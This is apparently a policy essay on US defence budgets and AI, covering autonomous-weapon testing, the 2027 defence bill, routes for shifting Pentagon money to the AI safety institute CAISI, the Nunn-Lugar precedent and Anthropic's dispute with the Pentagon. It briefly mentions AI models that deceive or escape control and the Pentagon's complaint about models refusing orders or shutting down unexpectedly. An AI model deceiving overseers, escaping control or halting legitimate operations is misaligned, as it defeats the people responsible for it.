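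DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the contest for repairing software flaws, offered $29.5 million in prizes, almost three times CAISI's 2026 funding ceiling. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, or 77 per cent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. The finalists released their systems as open-source software, so hospitals and water companies can benefit as well as armies. The contest is the best example in this field of defence money producing a public good, although it did not make weapons safer.

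While DARPA was developing new tests, the Pentagon cut back the office that judges test results. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would assess how it performs in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support, saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so they have more reason to overlook a bad result than an independent office does.

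### What the 2027 defence law would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 would put the review of autonomous weapons into law. It would require human supervision, fail-safe controls and a record, kept by each weapon, of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place, so that units could learn of faults that others had found. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, according to Liang.

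The draft rules came mostly from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the rules include a provision from Senator Mark Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether officials could still skip the review in an emergency.

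The House draft was less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which commander or operator is responsible for each use of force. The Senate's concern was with weapons, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House draft would also require guidelines for software that may "materially influence" decisions to use force, including software that helps choose targets.

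Both committees also wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. The House Armed Services Committee paired its new policy on autonomy with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. In its summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee called for security standards for AI agents and for the use of those agents "at scale and speed". It also added more than $1 billion for uncrewed ships and boats.

The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dates from 8 December. Its part on research and testing covers regional test hubs, corridors for testing small drones, deputy directors for the operational test office, and an alternative testing route for some programmes. The bill would also start a pilot programme on automated tools that protect the data AI systems use. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T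 Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate both released versions on 8 December. New test hubs would make it easier to find faults, but the test office also needs enough people to interpret the results.

### Is this the easiest safety money to find?

Supporters of spending more on assurance can appeal to people who would never vote to cut weapons. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is wasted and may kill the soldiers who launched it, so generals have their own reasons to want drones tested. The deaths that testing could prevent are also near and easy to imagine, unlike those in a future AI catastrophe. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the 2027 defence law to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The Senate committee's agreement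 in June shows that some of these aims have support in both parties.

However, its agreement was about rules, which cost less than tests. Congress set up a steering committee without a budget, and the Pentagon halved its test office and then proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds for 2027. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many deaths more testing would prevent. Military assurance may be the easiest safety work to defend in Washington, but judging by this record, it may still be hard to fund.

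The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, makes a more basic criticism. It argues that there is no evidence that military AI meets even rudimentary standards of safety engineering, and that people who debate AI safety ignore the systems already being used to kill. In safety engineering, a developer first states exactly what a system will do, where, and how often it will fail, then provides evidence. A high score on a general AI benchmark is weak evidence that a model can tell a combatant from a civilian. Outsiders usually can't check this because companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them.

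The institute's main examples are Lavender and Gospel, software that Israel has used to produce targets in Gaza. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the software was right about 90 per cent of the time, and approved it for wide use. If that accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examine each target independently.

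If the officers' account is right, the army measured an error rate and accepted it, so a lack of testing wasn't the only failure. A better test might have given a more accurate figure, but someone would still have had to decide that one mistake in ten was too many. The AI Now Institute therefore wants agreed limits on risk and independent checks as well as more tests. It says the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until developers can provide sufficient assurance.

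Its complaint about the safety debate is only partly right, because Apollo Research and Simmons-Edler and colleagues have both written about military systems. But Apollo worries mainly about models that deceive or escape control, and a model that follows its instructions perfectly can still put farmers on a target list. Money reserved from a drone budget might not address this problem either, because Lavender recommends targets and doesn't steer a weapon. The House's proposed guidelines come closer to covering it.

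### Whether reliable weapons would be used more

Some opponents of AI weapons fear that assurance would make them more acceptable and therefore more common. If better testing halves the average number of people killed by mistake in each attack, but commanders order twice as many attacks, the total number killed by mistake stays the same. The fear fits the officers' account of Lavender, in which the army expanded the system's use after a check that it considered satisfactory.

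How much this matters depends on what commanders would do with an untested weapon. Testing saves lives if they would use it anyway, but if they would leave it in storage, a successful test leads to attacks that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Hegseth's strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, and the Pentagon can waive its own reviews, so commanders would probably use many American weapons untested rather than store them. Withholding test money in the hope that commanders won't use untested weapons would risk other people's lives.

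The risk is smaller if testers can stop a weapon as well as approve it. American law keeps major weapons programmes from moving to full production until the operational test office has reported on them. Some of the drones that DAWG buys in small batches might never reach full production, so a rule that applied before their first use in combat would suit them better.

### Five per cent of a $1 billion budget

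Congress could reserve a fixed share of each autonomy budget for assurance. Five per cent of the $1 billion for DAWG in the House spending bill would be $50 million. That is five times CAISI's 2026 ceiling and a sixth of the annual savings the Pentagon expected from the cut to its test office.

Testing one weapon in one set of conditions to the standard of 1 error in 1,000 would take 3,000 flights and cost $15 million, so the whole sum would pay for tests of one weapon in three sets of conditions. If the Pentagon accepted 1 error in 100, about 300 flights would be enough for each test, and the whole sum would cover 33 combinations of weapon and conditions. Testers would have to reserve the stricter standard for weapons that could attack people without an operator's approval, and rely on simulation for much of the rest.

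The reserve would only modestly reduce the number of weapons DAWG could buy. If it spent the rest of its budget on drones at an assumed $50,000 each, it would get 19,000 instead of 20,000. Suppose that 12,000 of the 20,000 untested drones, or 60 per cent, would hit the right target. The smaller fleet would match that if testing and repairs raised the share to a little over 63 per cent. A general could support the reserve on military grounds alone, which makes it easier to pass.

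Congress would have to add the reserve on top of the existing test budget so that current spending isn't relabelled to fill it. The operational test office should control the money so that DAWG doesn't evaluate its own weapons. Congress could also set aside $10 million of the $50 million for methods that researchers can publish, as DARPA did with its tools against deception, and only that part would count as safety or security research.

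The reserve would reduce the risk that American weapons hit the wrong people, attack friendly forces, start a crisis by malfunctioning or come under the control of an enemy who has tampered with them. It would not stop a government from deliberately using a reliable weapon against the wrong people. Russian and Chinese weapons would be no safer unless their makers adopted the published methods. A rival might also respond to better American drones by building more of its own.

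It would also do very little about companies' general models. The AI Futures Steering Committee is meant to consider these models, at least those the Pentagon might use or face. Ten staff for the committee, at an assumed $250,000 each, would cost $2.5 million a year, a twentieth of the reserve. The committee closes on 31 December 2027, so Congress would have to extend it as well as pay for the staff.

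## How a government can move money from weapons to safety

Suppose Congress wants to take $80 million from DAWG and give it to CAISI, to bring the testing body's budget up to the $100 million that Obernolte suggested. Cutting DAWG's budget would not by itself give CAISI anything, because Congress funds the two offices through different bills and the Pentagon isn't allowed to transfer the money on its own.

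### Why a dollar cut from weapons stays in the Pentagon

Congress divides its yearly spending among 12 bills, and a separate subcommittee in each chamber writes each one. DAWG's money is in the defence bill, while CAISI's is in the bill for commerce, justice and science because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. For 2026 Congress put $838.7 billion in the defence bill and $78.0 billion in the other, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch*.

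In a normal year, the House and Senate first agree on a total for the whole government. The appropriations committees then divide their share among the subcommittees, and each subcommittee's share becomes its limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforceable Spending Allocations in the Congressional Budget Process* (2025) explains that any member can object to a bill that exceeds its limit, and that the objection blocks the bill unless the chamber waives the rule. Cutting $80 million from DAWG makes room under the defence limit but does not raise the civilian limit. The defence subcommittee can then spend the money on ships, or leave it unspent so that the government borrows less.

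An amendment on the House floor doesn't solve the problem, because a member who adds money to a spending bill usually has to cut the same amount from that bill (Tollestrup, *House Offset Amendments to Appropriations Bills*, 2014). To give CAISI $80 million, the member would have to take it from something else in the civilian bill, such as NASA or the FBI. Many of those programmes are already short of money. The House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 20 per cent and NASA's science programmes by 18 per cent, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). CAISI's parent agency would lose $160 million, leaving it with about $1 billion.

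The House committee started dividing the 2027 money before Congress had adopted a budget resolution, so it first set "interim" limits, according to Hill Heat's *Continuation of Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Financial Services* (2026). Members can't enforce those limits with the usual objection, which makes it legally easier to shift money between bills. But the House bills favour defence: they would raise basic defence spending by $234 billion and cut other basic spending by $9 billion, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *House FY 2027 Appropriations Would Increase Spending Topline by $162 Billion*.

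Authorising a bigger budget for CAISI would not get around the limits either, because the appropriations committees could still provide less, or nothing.

Pentagon officials can't send CAISI the money on their own initiative. Federal law generally bars agencies from transferring money unless Congress has specifically allowed it, as the congressional auditor GAO explains in *Department of Defense--Transfer and Use of Defense Emergency Response Funds* (2005). Congress does give the Pentagon some freedom, because wars and fuel prices are hard to predict. In 2024 the Pentagon could transfer up to $6 billion among its own military accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). But the money had to go to an "unforeseen" military need that was a higher priority than the original one and that Congress had not already refused to fund. The leaders of four congressional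 committees had to approve each transfer in advance. They also reviewed shifts within a single research account that exceeded $15 million or 20 per cent of a budget line, whichever was less.

The House's 2027 defence bill would set the cap at $3 billion, half the 2024 level, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is still far more than $80 million. The restriction on what the money can be used for matters more, because Pentagon officials would struggle to describe a civilian agency's long-planned growth as an unforeseen military need.

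In 2019 the Pentagon stretched these powers to move $2.5 billion, some of it meant for personnel, to President Trump's wall on the Mexican border, despite objections from committee leaders. A federal appeals court ruled the transfer unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Border Barrier Litigation* (2020). But the Supreme Court let construction continue during the case, and it set the ruling aside in 2021 after President Biden had stopped the work. A determined president might therefore keep such a transfer in place for a while, but a safety programme that depended on one could lose its money in court or after the next election.

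### Routes that Congress could use

The most direct route is to lower the defence limit by $80 million and raise the civilian one by the same amount. Congressional leaders could do this most easily at the end of the year, when they often merge several spending bills and set their totals together. The increase would be about a tenth of 1 per cent of the civilian bill, which the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* puts at $77.341 billion. But the limit covers every agency in the bill, so unless Congress named CAISI as the recipient, the subcommittee could use the money to reverse part of NASA's cut.

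About $7.2 billion of that bill already counts as defence spending, mostly for the FBI's national security work. Congress could perhaps classify some of CAISI's work the same way, such as testing whether a model helps people attack computer networks. That might make the shift easier to defend to legislators who want the defence total to stay high, though it wouldn't provide any new money.

Congress can also order a transfer in the defence bill itself, without changing the limits. It regularly lets the Pentagon transfer money to a joint fund for a hospital near Chicago that the armed forces share with the Department of Veterans Affairs. A similar clause could send $80 million from DAWG's account to CAISI. If Congress wrote that the Pentagon "may" transfer the money, however, Hegseth could decline. Congress would also have to renew the clause each year, and CAISI would depend on a defence subcommittee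 that has no responsibility for the rest of its work.

A third option is to keep the money in the Pentagon but reserve it for safety or security research. Supporters of breast cancer research took this route in 1992, when budget rules made it hard to move defence money to civilian health agencies. Congress gave the Army $210 million for the research, and the Army still runs the programme. For AI, Congress could tell DARPA to fund university research on detecting hidden faults in models. Federal agencies can buy services from one another, so the Pentagon could also pay CAISI to test models it plans to use. Keeping the money in the Pentagon is probably the easiest option to get through Congress, because the defence committees keep control of it. For the same reason, the research may serve the Pentagon's needs first.

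Funding safety research with new money avoids a fight over DAWG. Congress can exempt any amount of spending from the usual limits if it and the president both designate the spending as an emergency. In June 2026 the White House requested $87.6 billion in emergency money, mostly for defence after the war with Iran. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the request included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" without specifying what the money would buy. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the Pentagon, and he wanted Congress to add a separate line for such software. Supporters of safety research could also ask for a separate line, and $80 million would be less than 2 per cent of the $5.1 billion.

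Congress could also provide new money through reconciliation, but *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June 2026 senior senators doubted Congress would pass another reconciliation bill for defence. New money of either kind would increase funding for safety research without cutting funding for weapons, so it would not slow the development of swarms.

The process is simpler in Britain. Ministers settle departmental budgets among themselves, with the Treasury in charge, and Parliament almost never rejects the result. The prime minister could decide to move £20 million from the Ministry of Defence to the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science department, and Parliament would approve the new totals later. In February 2025 the government announced a much larger shift towards defence, cutting overseas aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for it. A government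 could therefore move money to AI safety quickly, but the next one could reverse the transfer just as quickly.

### How defence money paid for Soviet disarmament

The closest American precedent is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which used Pentagon money to secure and destroy the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The first attempt failed. In November 1991 the chairmen of the two armed services committees, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, added $1 billion in Soviet aid to a $291 billion defence bill. The money would have paid for humanitarian aid as well as dismantling weapons. Nunn and Aspin inserted it themselves while the House and Senate were negotiating the final text, so most members had never voted on it.

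They had to withdraw it within about a week. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* describes opposition from both parties during an economic downturn. Harris Wofford, a Democrat, had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing domestic needs, and Democratic leaders were accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting them. Bush's officials would say only that they had "no objection" to letting the president use Pentagon money. Nunn said colleagues told him they agreed with the plan but their constituents wanted help for Americans first.

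Less than two weeks later, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let Bush take up to $500 million from the defence budget to help the Soviets dismantle nuclear weapons. The same day, it voted 87 to 7 to approve $200 million for an airlift of food and medicine.

Nunn now had a Republican partner, Richard Lugar, and leaders of both parties had agreed to stop using the issue against each other. Ashton Carter, then at Harvard, had briefed senators on what could happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the state broke up. The new plan was also smaller and clearer in purpose, because it separated dismantling weapons from feeding people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*, the Soviets had asked for help with nearly 15,000 tactical nuclear weapons, and the White House now supported the plan. The $500 million was a sixth of 1 per cent of the defence budget. Lugar told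 senators that they could seize the opportunity or watch weapons of mass destruction spread.

The final law reduced the $500 million to $400 million and allowed the president to transfer the money only "to the extent provided in an appropriations Act", so the U.S. Congress had to pass a second law. The session was almost over, and a speaker in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Debate* noted that only one spending bill was left, an emergency supplemental. Congress put the permission in that bill, and Bush signed both laws in December.

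Nunn-Lugar was in effect a reserved share within the defence budget. The money came from working capital and from operations and maintenance, which pays for things like training, fuel and repairs. Congress didn't cancel any American weapon to provide it, and the president had to transfer it to other defence accounts, not to a civilian agency.

### What the programme achieved and what it wasted

By the time Lugar left the Senate in 2013, his office had counted more than 7,600 deactivated warheads, about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles and 33 dismantled missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent their last nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of poorly guarded weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan.

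The programme was not responsible for all of this. Arms treaties already required many of the cuts, and a "deactivated" warhead has been taken off its missile or aircraft but not necessarily dismantled. But the new governments were desperately short of money, and without American equipment and contractors they would probably have destroyed the missiles later or guarded them less well.

Progress was slow at first. The Pentagon had to negotiate agreements with four new countries, and for two years the money came out of accounts whose managers had planned to spend it on other things. From fiscal 1994 Congress gave the programme its own appropriation. In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* criticised the programme for having done "relatively little" and for becoming a Pentagon bureaucracy that paid for things such as housing for former Soviet officers. Much of the destruction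 took place later, so it was too early to judge the programme's results.

Cato's other objection, that American money eased the Russian military's budget problems and so let Russia spend more of its own on modern weapons and the war in Chechnya, is harder to dismiss. The size of this effect depends on what Russia would have paid for anyway. American money for scrapping old submarines freed very little if Russia would otherwise have left them to rust, but if Russia would have paid for the work itself, American taxpayers indirectly helped to fund its military.

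The Pentagon wasted about $95 million on a Siberian plant to dispose of missile fuel. After spending the money, it learned that Russia had already used the fuel to launch spacecraft. American officials had relied on Russian assurances instead of requiring a binding commitment to supply the fuel.

Others objected to paying for Nunn-Lugar with defence money. In 1995, when a defence bill included another $365 million for the programme, the Heritage Foundation's *The Defense Budget for Defense* argued that defence money should improve American military capabilities and that the $365 million should go to B-2 bombers. The programme survived, and the House's 2027 defence bill includes $221 million for it. That is $61.5 million less than in 2026 but 11 times the $20 million that the House Science Committee proposed for CAISI.

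### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

The people who knew how to build missiles were still there after the missiles were destroyed. Russian government funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea, so they gave the scientists grants for civilian research.

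Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber studied whether the grants worked. Their *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, presented in 2005, describes a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 per cent among scientists who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among those who had not, according to the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, published under the same title. Russian grants made no such difference. Of the scientists surveyed, 61 per cent said that Western money had encouraged Russian researchers to do more work with non-military uses.

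The evidence is weaker than Ball's conclusion that "the programs work". Scientists who win foreign grants tend to be more successful and better connected abroad, so they might have been less interested in working in North Korea even without the money. Scientists who say in a survey that they would consider a job there may also never take one. The State Department programme that funded the survey also ran some of the grants that Ball and Gerber were assessing. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept them out of its institutes, so they couldn't survey many of the nuclear specialists who worried Western governments most.

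Keeping most scientists at home may also not be enough. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause damage without emigrating.

In 1994 the Department of Energy started a programme to give Soviet-era weapons scientists civilian work and, eventually, jobs in private companies. It reported supporting over 16,770 scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that some of the money was going to people it was not meant for. In the 97 projects it examined, more than half of the roughly 6,450 people paid did not claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The department also claimed 2,790 new private-sector jobs, but it had relied on companies and institutes to report them honestly.

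The department had no plan for ending the programme, even after a senior Russian official said that his country no longer needed it. In September 2007 it had about $30 million unspent, more than Congress had provided for that whole year, because reviews were slow and projects started late. Plenty of money and a clear list of institutes did not ensure that the department spent the money quickly or well.

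A private programme that wasn't aimed at weapons scientists provides better evidence that grants can keep people in research. After the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros gave small grants, typically $500, to more than 28,000 scientists. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists who narrowly qualified for a grant with similar scientists who narrowly missed out. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the eligibility cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science. Ganguli argues that money has such large effects when a country has many trained scientists and little funding for them.

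American drone engineers, by contrast, could probably find other weapons jobs. A grant that kept a Russian physicist in the laboratory would hardly cover an American engineer's moving costs, so a programme to retrain AI weapons engineers would have to offer pay that competes with commercial salaries. GAO's findings also suggest that the government should check that applicants have worked on AI weapons before paying to retrain them.

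### A conversion programme that lost its support

The United States tried to turn some of its military research to civilian use after the Cold War. In 1993, Congress provided $927 million through the Pentagon for research on technologies with both military and commercial uses, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (1993). The central programme, the Technology Reinvestment Project, paid teams of defence companies, commercial companies, universities and laboratories to develop products such as hybrid engines that could power buses and also make tanks harder to detect. Teams had to pay at least half the cost and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years.

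Some businesses supported the project because they wanted help against foreign competitors. Defence researchers wanted cheaper technology for the armed forces, and trade unions and peace groups wanted civilian jobs to replace lost defence work. President Clinton encouraged the unions and peace groups by also calling the project "Operation Restore Jobs". But its managers had designed it to help the military, and research grants were a slow way to replace lost jobs. Labour and peace groups lost interest, and business support stayed weak, according to Jay Stowsky's 1997 account, *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

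After Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, the House Appropriations Committee voted along party lines in 1995 to take back $425 million that Congress had already approved and $77 million left from the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Axes Defense Conversion*. Congress also required that most members of the panels choosing projects represent the armed services. GAO's *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995) reported that by May 1995 the Pentagon had changed the project to emphasize military needs more. The Pentagon ended the project after fiscal 1996 and replaced it with one focused more clearly on the armed forces.

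Critics on the other side thought the programme had been too military from the start. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Key Problems* cites research by a pro-conversion group that found a large majority of the government's dual-use projects were strongly oriented towards military production. The money wasn't obviously wasted, though. SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits* reports that a later Pentagon review of 112 of the 133 technology development projects found benefits, although the Pentagon was assessing its own programme.

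Stowsky compares the reinvestment project with the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which CAISI's parent agency ran to help manufacturers. By the mid-1990s the partnership had more than 40 centres in over 30 states, and the same Republican Congress expanded it. The reinvestment project chose its grants by competition, which prevented favours to particular districts but gave few legislators a local reason to defend it. An AI safety programme that funded only the best proposals could have the same weakness, because many of those would come from a few universities and research groups.

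### What carries over to AI

Nunn-Lugar shows that Congress will take money from ordinary military spending when it believes doing so will make the country safer. The share it approved, a sixth of 1 per cent, would be about $1.8 billion of the House's 2027 defence bill. That is nearly twice what the bill gives DAWG and more than 20 times the $80 million for CAISI.

But senators kept America's own weapons and paid to secure those of a weakened rival that wanted help destroying them, so they didn't have to choose between American weapons and safety. The AI proposal would be comparable only if China asked the United States to help dismantle Chinese drones. Nunn-Lugar is therefore good evidence that defence money can pay for safety, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether Congress would cut a promising American weapon to do so. Nixon's decision to end the biological weapons programme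 in 1969 is closer to such a cut, although it was made by a president rather than Congress.

The danger in 1991 was also easier to see. Senators knew that the weapons existed, roughly how many there were and that the state guarding them was falling apart. No comparable event has shown legislators what spending on AI safety research would prevent. A serious accident or attack involving AI could change votes as fast as the Soviet collapse did, so supporters would benefit from having a short, costed plan ready. Nunn and Lugar succeeded partly because they could offer a smaller plan within days after their first one failed.

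Cato's point about Russian budgets also applies to AI companies. If the government pays a company for safety research it would have done anyway, the company can spend its own money on making its models more capable. This is a reason to fund universities, non-profits and public bodies first, or to require companies to match the money, as the Technology Reinvestment Project did.

That project also shows the risk of leaving a civilian aim under Pentagon control. Its managers had to justify each grant by its military value, and the pressure increased when control of Congress changed parties. A DARPA fund for AI safety could likewise shift towards research that makes targeting more reliable. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the fund to publish its results and by giving outside scientists a majority on the panels that choose projects, although a later Congress could change those rules.

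Work with countable results would be easiest to defend. Lugar's office could list the missiles and submarines destroyed, and a programme to repair open-source software could similarly list the flaws it fixed. The results of protecting model weights are harder to count, but outside teams could report whether they were able to steal a laboratory's weights before and after it improved its defences. Software repair and weight protection account for $95 million of the $500 million portfolio. Both protect the country from foreign attackers, so the defence committees could fund them without sending the money to another subcommittee.

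## Who supports and who opposes the shift

Congress could fund safety research in several ways, but only if enough members support one of them. Many groups want more money for AI safety or security, and some want less for weapons, but hardly anyone with power over the budget has asked to move money from weapons to the research.

| Group | More money for AI safety or security? | Less money for AI weapons? |
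|---|---|---|
| White House and Pentagon | Some, preferably from companies | No |
| Republicans in Congress | Often, in small amounts | No |
| Democrats in Congress | Often | A minority |
| Defence-technology firms | Not a priority | No |
| AI companies | Yes | No, though Anthropic limits some uses |
| AI safety researchers | Yes | Divided |
| Arms-control groups | Not a priority | Most want rules first |
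| Anti-militarist groups | Not a priority | Yes |
| American public | Wants safety rules, but pollsters rarely ask about spending | Depends on the question |

### The White House and the Pentagon

The Trump administration has endorsed some AI safety research. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investing in making models easier to understand and control, and assigned CAISI to test them for national security risks. But in its fiscal 2026 budget, the administration proposed cutting about $325 million from CAISI's parent agency, and the following year it requested $54.6 billion for DAWG.

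Since then, the administration has mostly asked companies to do the safety work. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. In the one-page text, they promise four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and an independent committee of each company's board, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*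 (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Those controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

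Companies can hire auditors without a vote in Congress, so the accord could increase safety spending faster than a budget bill. It could also weaken the case for public money, because officials can say the industry is already dealing with the problem. But an auditor checks one company's models for that company. The accord doesn't pay for research that everyone can use or change the weapons budget.

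### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The administration put pressure on Anthropic when the company tried to limit what the armed forces could do with its AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. The Pentagon also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains that this law gives the president powers over private industry.

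Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on improving them. He was therefore proposing more work on reliability rather than a smaller weapons budget. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said barred mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

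On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's model Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. That deadline passed in early September, but on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

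Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts upheld only one of the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the other as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

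On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

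The dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, so it is only indirect evidence about budgets. Hegseth's lawyers argued that a model that refuses some orders is itself a danger to national security, so a Pentagon safety research fund under the same leadership would probably favour work on making models carry out orders reliably over work on when they should refuse.

The dispute also gave other companies a reason to be careful about objecting to a contract. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and a company with fewer civilian customers might not have survived a similar loss.

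### Both parties in Congress

In Congress, support for CAISI crosses party lines. The best evidence is the House Science Committee's unanimous vote for a bill that would put the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The same committee voted 29 to 0 for the shared research computers. Obernolte also tried to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment along with the one for $100 million, according to Roll Call. The unanimous vote may partly reflect that the bill doesn't commit a large sum.

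CAISI's future is also tied to the more divisive question of whether to override state AI laws. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a broader AI bill that includes the centre but would override many of those laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some people who want more money for CAISI may therefore oppose the bill that provides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

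Other proposals have sponsors from both parties. One House bill would require audits and transparency reports from companies that develop the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). After attacks on water systems, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and other sponsors proposed a $100 million pilot programme to give companies that run essential services free access to advanced models for cyber defence (Starks, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, 2026). That is ten times CAISI's ceiling for 2026, though the money would mostly pay for using AI rather than for research. Larger sums seem easier to propose after an attack that voters have heard of.

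Support for AI weapons is at least as broad. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would create a separate military command for robotic and autonomous systems, led by a four-star officer. A committee staff member said the command would help the armed forces "integrate and go fast", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. Members debated and rejected amendments to lower the bill's total.

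Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, one of the nine who voted against the bill, said he couldn't support it unless the war with Iran ended or Congress authorised the war, so the nine votes can't all be counted as votes against drones. Democrats on the committee also won the rules on human judgment and testing described earlier, which they could not have done if they had refused to work on the bill.

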